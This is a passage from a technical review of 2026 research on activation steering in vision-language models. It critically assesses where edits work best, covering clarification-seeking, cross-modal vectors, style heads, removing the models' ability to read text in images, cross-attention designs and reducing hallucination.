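Asking for clarification is a clearer case of style, because the model can have the same information about the picture whether it asks or guesses. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. The model should ask which man the user means or say what each one is holding. If there is only one man, it should answer directly.

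The experiments covered three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The ClearVQA dataset supplied examples of asking for clarification, and AQuA supplied examples of listing the possible answers. For each decoder layer, the method subtracted the average activation for answers that pick one interpretation from the average for answers that recognise the ambiguity.

They built this contrast in two ways. One appends each full answer separately to the same picture and question, so the vector can also capture differences in length and wording. The other puts both answers in the prompt as options A and B and appends only the letter of the chosen option. Each type of answer is option A about half the time, so the vector doesn't simply represent the letter.

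After trying every decoder layer, Riedler and colleagues chose layers 20 to 24, or layer 21 alone, for all three models. They add the vector at each generation step. In InternVL3.5-8B, these layers come after layer 18, where deleting visual information lost most of its effect in the sweep by Zhou, Hu and colleagues. This fits the idea that the model processes the image before determining how to answer. But Riedler and colleagues chose the layers using results averaged over models and datasets, so they may not be the best layers for InternVL3.5-8B.

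Steering alone worked poorly. On ambiguous questions from ClearVQA, Qwen3-VL-8B asked for clarification 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with an instruction to ask when necessary, and 92% with both. However, the combination also made models ask or list answers when the question was clear. Across all models and datasets, they responded this way to 86.4% of ambiguous questions and 66.3% of clear ones.

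AmbiSteer adds the vector when a classifier labels the question ambiguous and subtracts it when the classifier labels the question clear. The table shows the percentage of questions that got the right kind of response with the multiple-choice vectors at layers 20 to 24. Half the questions are ambiguous, so a model that always answered directly would score 50%.

| Desired response | Model | Instruction | Instruction and steering | AmbiSteer | AmbiSteer with perfect classification |
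|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | InternVL3.5-8B | 55.2 | 60.7 | 73.2 | 87.0 |
| Ask | Molmo2-8B | 60.7 | 55.5 | 75.2 | 96.2 |
| Ask | Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 51.3 | 73.8 | 92.7 |
| List | InternVL3.5-8B | 60.7 | 67.3 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
| List | Molmo2-8B | 66.0 | 55.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| List | Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.2 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

Riedler and colleagues emphasise the rise from 59.0% with the instruction and steering to 77.0% with AmbiSteer. The instruction alone averaged 61.6%, so the gain over the better baseline is about 15 points rather than 18. They also didn't test the simpler method of giving the instruction only when the classifier flags a question as ambiguous. The gain therefore comes from classification and steering together, and we can't tell how much steering adds.

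Steering layer 21 alone averaged 78.2%, which was at least as good as steering five layers. Vectors from full answers averaged about 71%, but they worked much better than the multiple-choice vectors when Molmo2 had to list answers (87.7% against 74.7% with five layers).

The classifier uses Qwen3-VL's state at the last prompt token, at decoder layer 22 for asking and layer 23 for listing. It identified ambiguous questions with 77.2% accuracy on ClearVQA, while classifiers built on CLIP and three other separate vision-language systems reached 59.7% to 66.3%. This fits the argument for the decoder, since ambiguity depends on the question as well as the picture. But the comparison did not test the encoders inside the three steered models. On AQuA, even a classifier that used only the text reached 83.7%, so the wording alone often reveals the ambiguity.

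A response can also take the intended form but contain factual errors. A human annotator checked AmbiSteer's responses to 50 ambiguous AQuA questions per model. Between 26 and 31 responses per model listed several possible answers and were factually correct, while another 9 to 16 did so but contained factual errors. The annotator didn't check unsteered responses, so we can't tell whether steering caused those errors.

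### Vectors shared by text and image generation

Some models generate both text and images with the same network. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector computed from one kind of output can steer the other. They used UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion).

The text vector for emotion is the activation for sentences like "a person is happy" minus the activation for sentences like "a person is sad." An image vector comes from edited versions of the same picture. The vector is added to tokens as the model generates them, in four neighbouring layers (eight in Emu3.5), with separate tests a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model.

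A judge model compares steered and unsteered outputs and picks the one that shows more of a named quality. Zeng and colleagues average its success rate over a range of strengths and calculate

recovery = success with the transferred vector / success with a vector from the target's own kind of output

If an image vector steers text with a success rate of 0.6 and a text vector does so with 0.8, recovery is 75%. In UniAR's middle layers, average recovery was 84% for images and 74% for text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, with recovery of 110% and 120%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak image vectors in those two models.

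The best layers for steering depended on the direction of transfer. Text vectors steered images best in the middle layers of all three models. Image vectors steered text best in the early layers of UniAR and the late layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid.

Emotion is the closest of the eight measured concepts to tone, and its recovery averaged 95% in both directions. In the text test, the model had to describe a day in the city that included a given subject. It had no photograph to work from, so it could make the text happier by describing happier events. The result therefore doesn't show that the vector changes tone while preserving facts. Fluency also fell to about three quarters of its normal level at the strength where text steering worked best.

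Zeng and colleagues looked at style more directly in UniAR, but only through examples. They computed a vector for formal language from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go." Adding it during image generation made clothing and rooms more formal. A vector from low-resolution pictures made the model write shorter texts, mention blur and sometimes express confusion. Other vectors shortened the text much less, if at all, so the shortening wasn't simply a general effect of steering.

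These examples show that a difference in style between sentences can become a difference in content between pictures, and that a vector derived from images can change the length of text. But all the edits act in the shared network that generates the output, which corresponds to the decoder in LLaVA, so none of them tests a vision encoder.

### Style heads in text-only models

The most detailed evidence on tone comes from text-only models. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied six personas, including humorous, passionate and sycophantic ones, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed a vector for each persona from responses written with and without instructions to adopt it.

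Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and three in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B contributed strongly to all six of each model's vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the main heads in layer 20 sharply weakened the personas without lowering scores for coherence, knowledge or following instructions. Removing random heads did not weaken the personas.

Izawa and colleagues then compared five ways of steering. They measured how strongly each could produce or suppress a persona while coherence stayed at 80 out of 100 or higher. For making Qwen2.5-7B humorous, the average scores were:

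| Where they took and added the vector | Humour score |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward sublayer | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 |
| Three style heads | 60.7 |
| Style heads and heads that oppose them | 41.1 |

Steering the three style heads was best in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Izawa and colleagues conclude that the intervention site is crucial, but the choice of vector may explain their results instead. Adding a vector to one head's output has the same effect as adding it to the whole attention output or to the residual stream just afterwards. So if the last four methods in the table act in the same layer, they differ only in the vector they add. The style-head version keeps only the part of the persona vector that comes from three heads. Its advantage would then come from a cleaner vector,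 which an ordinary layer edit could add just as well.

The study also shows why style edits need to be tested on free-form writing. In Qwen2.5-7B, for most personas, edits strong enough to make the model's writing incoherent barely changed its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

The same heads might exist in vision-language models, since LLaVA and its text-only base model shared most of their important colour heads in Yu and Ananiadou's study. Izawa and colleagues found style heads in Gemma 3 12B, which accepts images, but they tested personas only with text. In that model and in a larger text-only one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the heads were spread over several layers, so we can't assume one layer controls style.

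### Comparing the encoder and decoder

*Head Pursuit*, SteerVLM and AmbiSteer provide most of the evidence on steering how a model responds to a given picture. All three edit the decoder, and none compares an encoder edit with a decoder edit for style.

Researchers could usefully compare edits to the encoder and the decoder by asking two questions about each picture, one that calls for a brief answer and one for a detailed description. They would compute vectors for both components, adjust the vectors' strengths until both shortened the brief answers equally, and then measure how much each shortened the detailed descriptions. They could also check every answer for the same visible facts to see whether either edit had changed the content.

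## How the best site changes with the architecture

Nearly all the edits described so far act in models that insert the image tokens once, before the decoder's first layer. Other designs feed image features into several layers or keep them out of the token sequence, so a layer that is good to edit in LLaVA may be a poor choice in those models. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) intervened on one decoder layer at a time to remove five models' ability to read text in images and find out how much the design matters.

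### Removing text reading layer by layer

They took photographs that contain writing, such as signs and labels, and made a copy of each with the writing painted over. Using 315 photographs, they subtracted the copy's activations from the original's at every decoder layer. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the difference. At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, one direction accounted for 72.9% of the variance.

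The edit projects the top few directions out of the residual stream at both image and text tokens, so the results show which layers are sensitive but not which token positions. As a control, Steinberg and Gal painted over random boxes that contained no writing and computed directions from those images. Removing these directions lowered reading accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 69.6 for the text directions.

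The table shows the layer where the edit lowered accuracy the most, and by how many percentage points. All the directions come from the photographs. OCRBench contains regular, irregular and artistic text, and InfoVQA contains infographics.

| Model | How image features enter | Photographs | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | DeepStack | Layer 18 of 36 (−69.6) | Layer 30 (−30.8) | Layer 4 (−22.0) |
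| Qwen3-VL-2B | DeepStack | Layer 26 of 28 (−62.4) | Layer 26 (−20.0) | Layer 26 (−72.0) |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Once | Layer 8 of 32 (−44.3) | Layer 1 (−4.0) | Layer 10 (−18.0) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Once | Layer 2 of 36 (−75.3) | Layer 2 (−69.0) | Layer 17 (−29.0) |

On the photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B was most sensitive halfway through the decoder, Phi-4 at 25% of depth, and InternVL3.5 at 6%. The fifth model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was most sensitive at layer 17 of 36, where removing five directions lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 42.3%.

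### What else the edit changes

An edit that stops a model from reading is useful only if the model can still do other tasks. Steinberg and Gal tested counting, spatial reasoning and general questions about real-world photographs. The table gives accuracy on these tasks before and after the edit.

| Model | Layers edited | Directions removed | Counting | Spatial | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
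| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17–19 | 5 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | 5 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 5 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 8 | 3 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 1 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 19–22 | 5 | 78.9 → 78.4 | 69.2 → 65.5 | 64.0 → 65.0 |

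Qwen3-VL-4B lost most of its ability to read and got better at counting. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text information competes with other visual information for room in the residual stream. The counting gain is uncertain, because two of their tables report different results for several related edits. For example, removing five directions at layer 19 improves counting by 4.8 points in one table and 0.2 in the other. The results for the edit to layers 17 to 19 match in both tables.

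The general scores for that model are also hard to explain. Editing layer 18 alone lowered its score from 75 to 62, yet editing layers 17, 18 and 19 together raised it to 76. All the general scores are whole or half percentages, which suggests the test had about 200 questions. The one-point gain would then be two more correct answers.

In InternVL3.5, removing a single direction at layer 2 reduced spatial accuracy from 69.2% to 25.0%. Steinberg and Gal conclude that inserting the image only once ties reading to general vision in the early layers. At layer 2, the image tokens are still close to the connector's output, so the direction may well represent all kinds of fine detail. A random-box control in this model would help test this, but the published control figures match Qwen3-VL-4B's, so they may not come from InternVL3.5.

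The last row of the table conflicts with Steinberg and Gal's conclusion. Editing layers 19 to 22 of InternVL3.5 lowered reading accuracy by 73.2 points, nearly as much as the most damaging early edit, and hardly affected the other abilities. Steinberg and Gal treat these layers as a control that shows little effect. If the 73.2-point drop is correct, the better place to remove reading from InternVL3.5 is just past the middle of the decoder, close to the best place in Qwen3-VL-4B. The figure may be a misprint, since removing three directions from layers 17 to 24 lowered reading accuracy by only 29.9 points.

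### Heads that attend to writing

Steinberg and Gal also looked for attention heads involved in reading. For each of the 720 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B, they divided its attention to writing by its attention to the background. They then switched off the 93 heads with the highest ratios, mostly in layers 17 to 24, and compared the result with ten random draws of 93 heads.

| Heads switched off | Change in reading accuracy | Change in counting accuracy |
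|---|---|---|
| 93 selected heads | −8.2 points | +5.0 points |
| 93 random heads | −2.1 ± 1.5 points | −6.8 ± 2.1 points |

The selected heads clearly differ from random ones, and the counting gain agrees with the layer edit. But switching off the selected heads only slightly reduced the model's ability to read, so most of the text information must also travel by other routes. The random heads apparently came from the whole decoder, while the selected ones were concentrated in the middle. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show whether the choice of heads matters beyond their depth.

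### Does DeepStack explain the difference?

In Qwen3-VL, DeepStack feeds features from encoder blocks 8, 16 and 24 into decoder layers 0, 1 and 2. Steinberg and Gal propose that the early decoder layers are busy combining these features, so the model doesn't process text until the middle of the network. Models that receive all their image tokens at once would have to process text sooner.

Qwen3-VL-4B has a smaller peak in sensitivity at layer 2, where DeepStack adds the last image features. An edit before layer 2 might therefore miss some of them, but DeepStack doesn't by itself explain the larger peak 16 layers later.

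The peaks also move too much between datasets for the design to determine them. On infographics, the order reverses: Qwen3-VL-4B is most sensitive at 11% of depth and InternVL3.5 at 49%. Steinberg and Gal say the dataset moves the peak within a band set by the architecture, but Qwen3-VL-4B's peaks at layers 4 and 30 are both far outside the band they give for it, which is layers 16 to 20. Qwen3-VL-2B uses DeepStack too, and its peak is near the end of the decoder on all three datasets.

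The method may account for part of the pattern. It removes a few directions at each layer, so it removes more of the text information at layers where that information is concentrated in fewer directions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the analysis captures the most variance at layers 16 to 20, which include the most sensitive layer. The peak in sensitivity could therefore show where text information is most concentrated, even if other layers use it just as much.

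A model can be most sensitive to intervention at an early layer even if its early layers do little of the image processing. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) copied image tokens unchanged past a range of decoder layers and stopped the text tokens from attending to them in that range. Skipping the first six layers this way preserved more than 90% of the benefit of having the image, including in InternVL2-8B, which, like InternVL3.5, inserts its image tokens once. Skipping a layer keeps the image information available to later layers, while projecting out a direction at layer 2 removes the information along that direction for all of them. InternVL3.5 may therefore be sensitive at layer 2 because every later layer depends on what passes through it.

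Palacios and colleagues also skipped five layers at a time to find where the decoder most needs to process the image. Skipping did the most harm around layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 of 32 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 of 36 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. All three models insert their image tokens once, yet that point ranges from 25% to 44% of the way through the decoder. The crossover depths that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured vary even more, and Zhou, Hu and colleagues put the boundary for image edits in InternVL3.5-8B at half depth.

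Training experiments give similar results. When Palacios and colleagues fine-tuned only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model reached 98.9% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning all the other layers gave 93.7%, although there are nearly twice as many of them. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, the corresponding layers were 8 to 25. Fine-tuning only those gave 100.4%, and fine-tuning the rest gave 98.0%.

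Two patching studies find similar routes in models with different designs. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), InternVL3.5-4B showed the same general pattern as Qwen3-VL-4B. For questions about relations between objects, information moved from the image tokens to the question's text and then to the last token. When the task was to recognise an object, the information didn't pass through the question's text. When the task was to locate an object, it did so for natural pictures but not for synthetic ones.

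*Counting Circuits* (2026) reports the same routing for counting in InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, of which only Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack. LLaVA-1.5 differed, apparently because counting information didn't reach the last prompt token. The proposed explanation, still a guess, is that training left this route underdeveloped. The method of inserting image tokens can't explain the difference between LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, because it is basically the same in both.

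### Connectors that receive the question

LLaVA starts combining the question with the image in the decoder. InstructBLIP starts combining them earlier, in the Q-Former. *Prompt-Aware Adapter* (2024) describes how the Q-Former's learned query vectors first incorporate the prompt through self-attention, then extract information from the image through cross-attention. The Q-Former's outputs enter the decoder as image tokens.

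Unlike LLaVA's connector, this design could in principle allow an edit inside the Q-Former whose effect depends on the user's question. For the apple labelled "iPod", the edit could suppress the label when the user asks about the fruit and leave it alone when the user asks what the label says. This is an inference from the design, not an experimental result.

The Q-Former also makes some edits harder. Its output vectors don't correspond to patches, so a researcher can't select an object's image tokens by drawing a box around it. ControlMLLM improved answers about written text less in InstructBLIP than in LLaVA. The Q-Former may be partly responsible, but the two models differ in other ways.

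### Image features outside the token sequence

Cross-attention models depart further from LLaVA's plan. Early vision-language transformers such as ViLBERT and LXMERT had separate modules through which text could attend to image features, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) recounts. Flamingo, published in 2022, added such modules to a large language model and kept most of that model's weights frozen. At a text position with state h, the update is

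h' = h + tanh(g) · CrossAttn(h, image)

CrossAttn is a weighted average of the image features after a linear map, with weights that depend on h. The gate g is a single learned number per layer, and tanh keeps its effect between −1 and 1. Suppose the cross-attention output is (2, −1). With g = 0, the state doesn't change. With g = 0.5, tanh(g) is about 0.46, and the layer adds (0.92, −0.46). Flamingo's gates all started at zero, so the model initially behaved like its original language model.

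Llama 3.2 Vision is the main current example of a cross-attention model in this research. It has one cross-attention layer for every four ordinary layers, which makes 8 of the 40 decoder layers in the 11B version. Palacios and colleagues note that its multimodal training never changed the language model's weights.

The design changes the options for anyone who wants to edit the model:

- The decoder has no image-token positions. An instruction such as "add this vector to all image tokens at layer 14" has no meaning there.
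- Image information enters only at the cross-attention layers. An edit between two of them acts on text states, and the next cross-attention layer can bring in the original image information again.
- All the cross-attention layers use the same projected image features, so one edit to those features reaches every one of them.
- Each cross-attention output is a separate site. Multiplying the output by 0.5 has the same effect as halving tanh(g), which in the example means lowering g from 0.5 to about 0.24.

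These points follow from the equations and need no experiment. They rule out some edits that might seem promising, but they don't establish which site works best.

Consider adding the same vector d to every projected image feature. In the plain form of cross-attention, this raises the attention score of every feature by the same amount, so the weights stay the same. Since the weights sum to 1, the output changes by W·d, where W is the linear map applied to the features. The edit therefore pushes every text position in the same direction at a given layer, whatever the picture shows. To make the model use one part of the picture more, the edit has to treat that part differently from the rest. (Some models normalise the features before computing the scores, so the weights would also shift somewhat.)

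Late edits might also work better in Llama 3.2 than in LLaVA. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, deleting visual information from the image tokens has little effect after about layer 12, probably because the text positions already contain it. In Llama 3.2, a late cross-attention layer can still bring in more visual information. Whether this makes late edits effective depends on how much the model relies on those layers.

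### What the cross-attention layers contribute

Tartaglini and colleagues ran their probes for scatter-plot coordinates on the decoder as well as the vision encoder. In Llama 3.2, accuracy jumped after the first cross-attention layer and kept rising gradually, but never reached the vision encoder's level. In LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy dropped sharply in the decoder and didn't recover, while in InternVL3 it stayed fairly high.

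The gap in probe accuracy may mean less in Llama 3.2 than in LLaVA-OneVision. Llama's decoder states belong to text positions, so a probe there can detect only what cross-attention has already brought in from the image features. The rest is still in those features, where later cross-attention layers can reach it. Low probe accuracy in this decoder therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the coordinates.

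Tartaglini and colleagues also swapped encoder activations between pairs of plots, and the designs behaved more alike in this test. At the first encoder layer, swapping only the patches that contain the relevant points always changed the answer as expected, which is almost the same as swapping the points in the picture. In deeper encoder layers, swapping only these patches had less effect, because the information had spread to other patches. An edit restricted to an object's patches is therefore likely to be most complete early in the encoder, whether or not the decoder uses cross-attention. Bachu and colleagues found that the choice of encoder layer also affects refusal in both designs.

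Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, found that the model's attention is very similar from one cross-attention layer to the next. Much of it goes to the same small set of image features, whatever the text position. To save memory, they passed the later cross-attention layers only the features that were among the most attended for at least one head in the first.

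| Features kept after the first cross-attention layer (11B model) | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1,685.9 | 46.7 |
| About half, chosen by attention | 72.1 | 1,682.8 | 47.3 |
| About 40%, chosen by attention | 71.4 | 1,669.1 | 45.3 |
| About 15%, chosen by attention | 62.3 | 1,586.1 | 33.0 |
| Half, at random | 67.0 | 1,537.1 | 44.7 |
| Every other feature | 71.8 | 1,627.7 | 46.0 |

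This experiment confirms that a change made after the first cross-attention layer can affect the model through all the later ones. Keeping only about 15% of the features for the later layers lowered the SEED-Bench score by 10 points, even though the first layer still received every feature, so the later layers must contribute something that the first doesn't.

Selecting features by attention worked only slightly better than keeping every other feature on SEED-Bench and MMVP, so many features are probably redundant. Layers with similar attention may still extract different information, because each layer applies its own linear map to the features.

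Palacios and colleagues tested the cross-attention layers more directly in the 90B version by keeping some active and switching the others off. The percentages are relative to the full model and averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Window of decoder layers | Only cross-attention layers inside the window active | Only those outside active |
|---|---|---|
| 10–65 | 103.5% | 39.5% |
| 15–65 | 99.8% | 44.6% |

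The number of layers doesn't explain the difference. The 90B model has 100 decoder layers, 20 of them cross-attention layers. If these are layers 3, 8, 13 and so on, the window from layer 15 to 65 contains ten of them and the other ten fall outside it. The average for the outer ten leaves out one group of benchmarks, but the gap is far too large for that omission to explain.

Scores near 40% probably mean the model gets almost nothing from the picture. For comparison, Palacios and colleagues also tested InternVL2-8B without a picture, and it kept about 47% of its normal score on the same seven benchmarks. The outer cross-attention layers of Llama 3.2 are therefore of little use on their own, and the model can do without them when the middle ones are active.

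The middle cross-attention layers are the obvious place to start when editing how this model uses the image. However, the experiment only shows where the model needs image information, not that strengthening those layers would make its answers more accurate.

### Scaling parts of the decoder in five models

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, patched and edited Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and four models that place image tokens in the sequence. They added enough noise to the image information to reduce POPE accuracy to chance, then restored one attention or feed-forward sublayer at a time and measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. They assign a sublayer to the grounding pathway if its effect is larger when the model normally answers correctly, and to the hallucination pathway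 if its effect is larger when the model normally invents an object.

In Llama 3.2, the sublayer most strongly linked to grounding was the cross-attention in layer 3, in the same part of the model where the probes' accuracy jumped. This appears to conflict with the finding that the 90B version performed well without its earliest cross-attention layers. Both results can be true if several layers supply overlapping information. Restoring one layer can then help a lot when the others carry noise, even if removing it does little harm when the others work normally. The difference in model size may also matter.

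To reduce hallucination, Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of sublayers in the hallucination pathway by a number below 1. In Llama 3.2, they halved the outputs of 20 sublayers. They chose the sublayers by measured effect, not by type, so this isn't a test of the cross-attention gates alone. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model answered "yes" when asked if an absent object was present.

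| Model | Chosen sublayers scaled | Random sublayers scaled | Average difference projected out | Probe directions added to heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −14.0 | +7.2 | +1.0 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.4 | +1.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −2.0 | not run | not run | −0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | −10.0 | +0.7 | +1.5 | −11.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | −6.5 | not run | not run | −0.5 |

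Llama 3.2 improved the most, and the random control shows that the choice of sublayers matters. Liu and colleagues say Llama 3.2's cross-attention design produces a more concentrated hallucination pathway, but that pathway has 20 sublayers, more than any other model's except LLaVA's. Llama 3.2 also had more room to improve because it hallucinated most often before the edit, and a result from one model can't establish that the design is the reason it improved more.

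The improvement may also come partly from answering "no" more often. Half the POPE questions are about objects that are present, so a 14-point drop in false "yes" answers should raise accuracy by 7 points if nothing else changes. Liu and colleagues instead report that accuracy fell by at most 2 points. If it stayed level, Llama 3.2's correct "yes" answers must also have fallen by about 14 points. With the probe directions in InternVL3-8B, false "yes" answers fell by 11 points and accuracy by 1, so correct "yes" answers must have fallen by 13.

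Scaling down the wrong sublayers can produce an even better hallucination score. When Liu and colleagues reduced Llama's grounding sublayers to a quarter of their normal output, false "yes" answers fell from 26% to 2% on 100 questions. But accuracy also fell, from 81% to 60%, because the model had nearly stopped answering "yes".

### How far a site carries over

An apparent difference between architectures can come from which token researchers choose to patch. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) reports patching experiments on BLIP, an older cross-attention model, and on LLaVA. In BLIP, patching cross-attention heads revealed some that mattered across several tasks and had identifiable functions. In LLaVA, patching self-attention heads revealed no such heads at the answer token, but six at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply.

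Liu and colleagues compared their five models by expressing each layer's position as a fraction of total depth. They report that the models share a broad arrangement, with grounding sublayers mostly in the middle and later parts of the decoder. They base this on a statistical test that found no significant difference between the models, which is weaker evidence than showing that the arrangements match.

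The models' detailed profiles of which layers matter were at most weakly correlated (|r| ≤ 0.33). InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B, which share an architecture, were no more alike than models from different families. Someone who finds a good layer in the 8B version would therefore need to search again in the 14B version.
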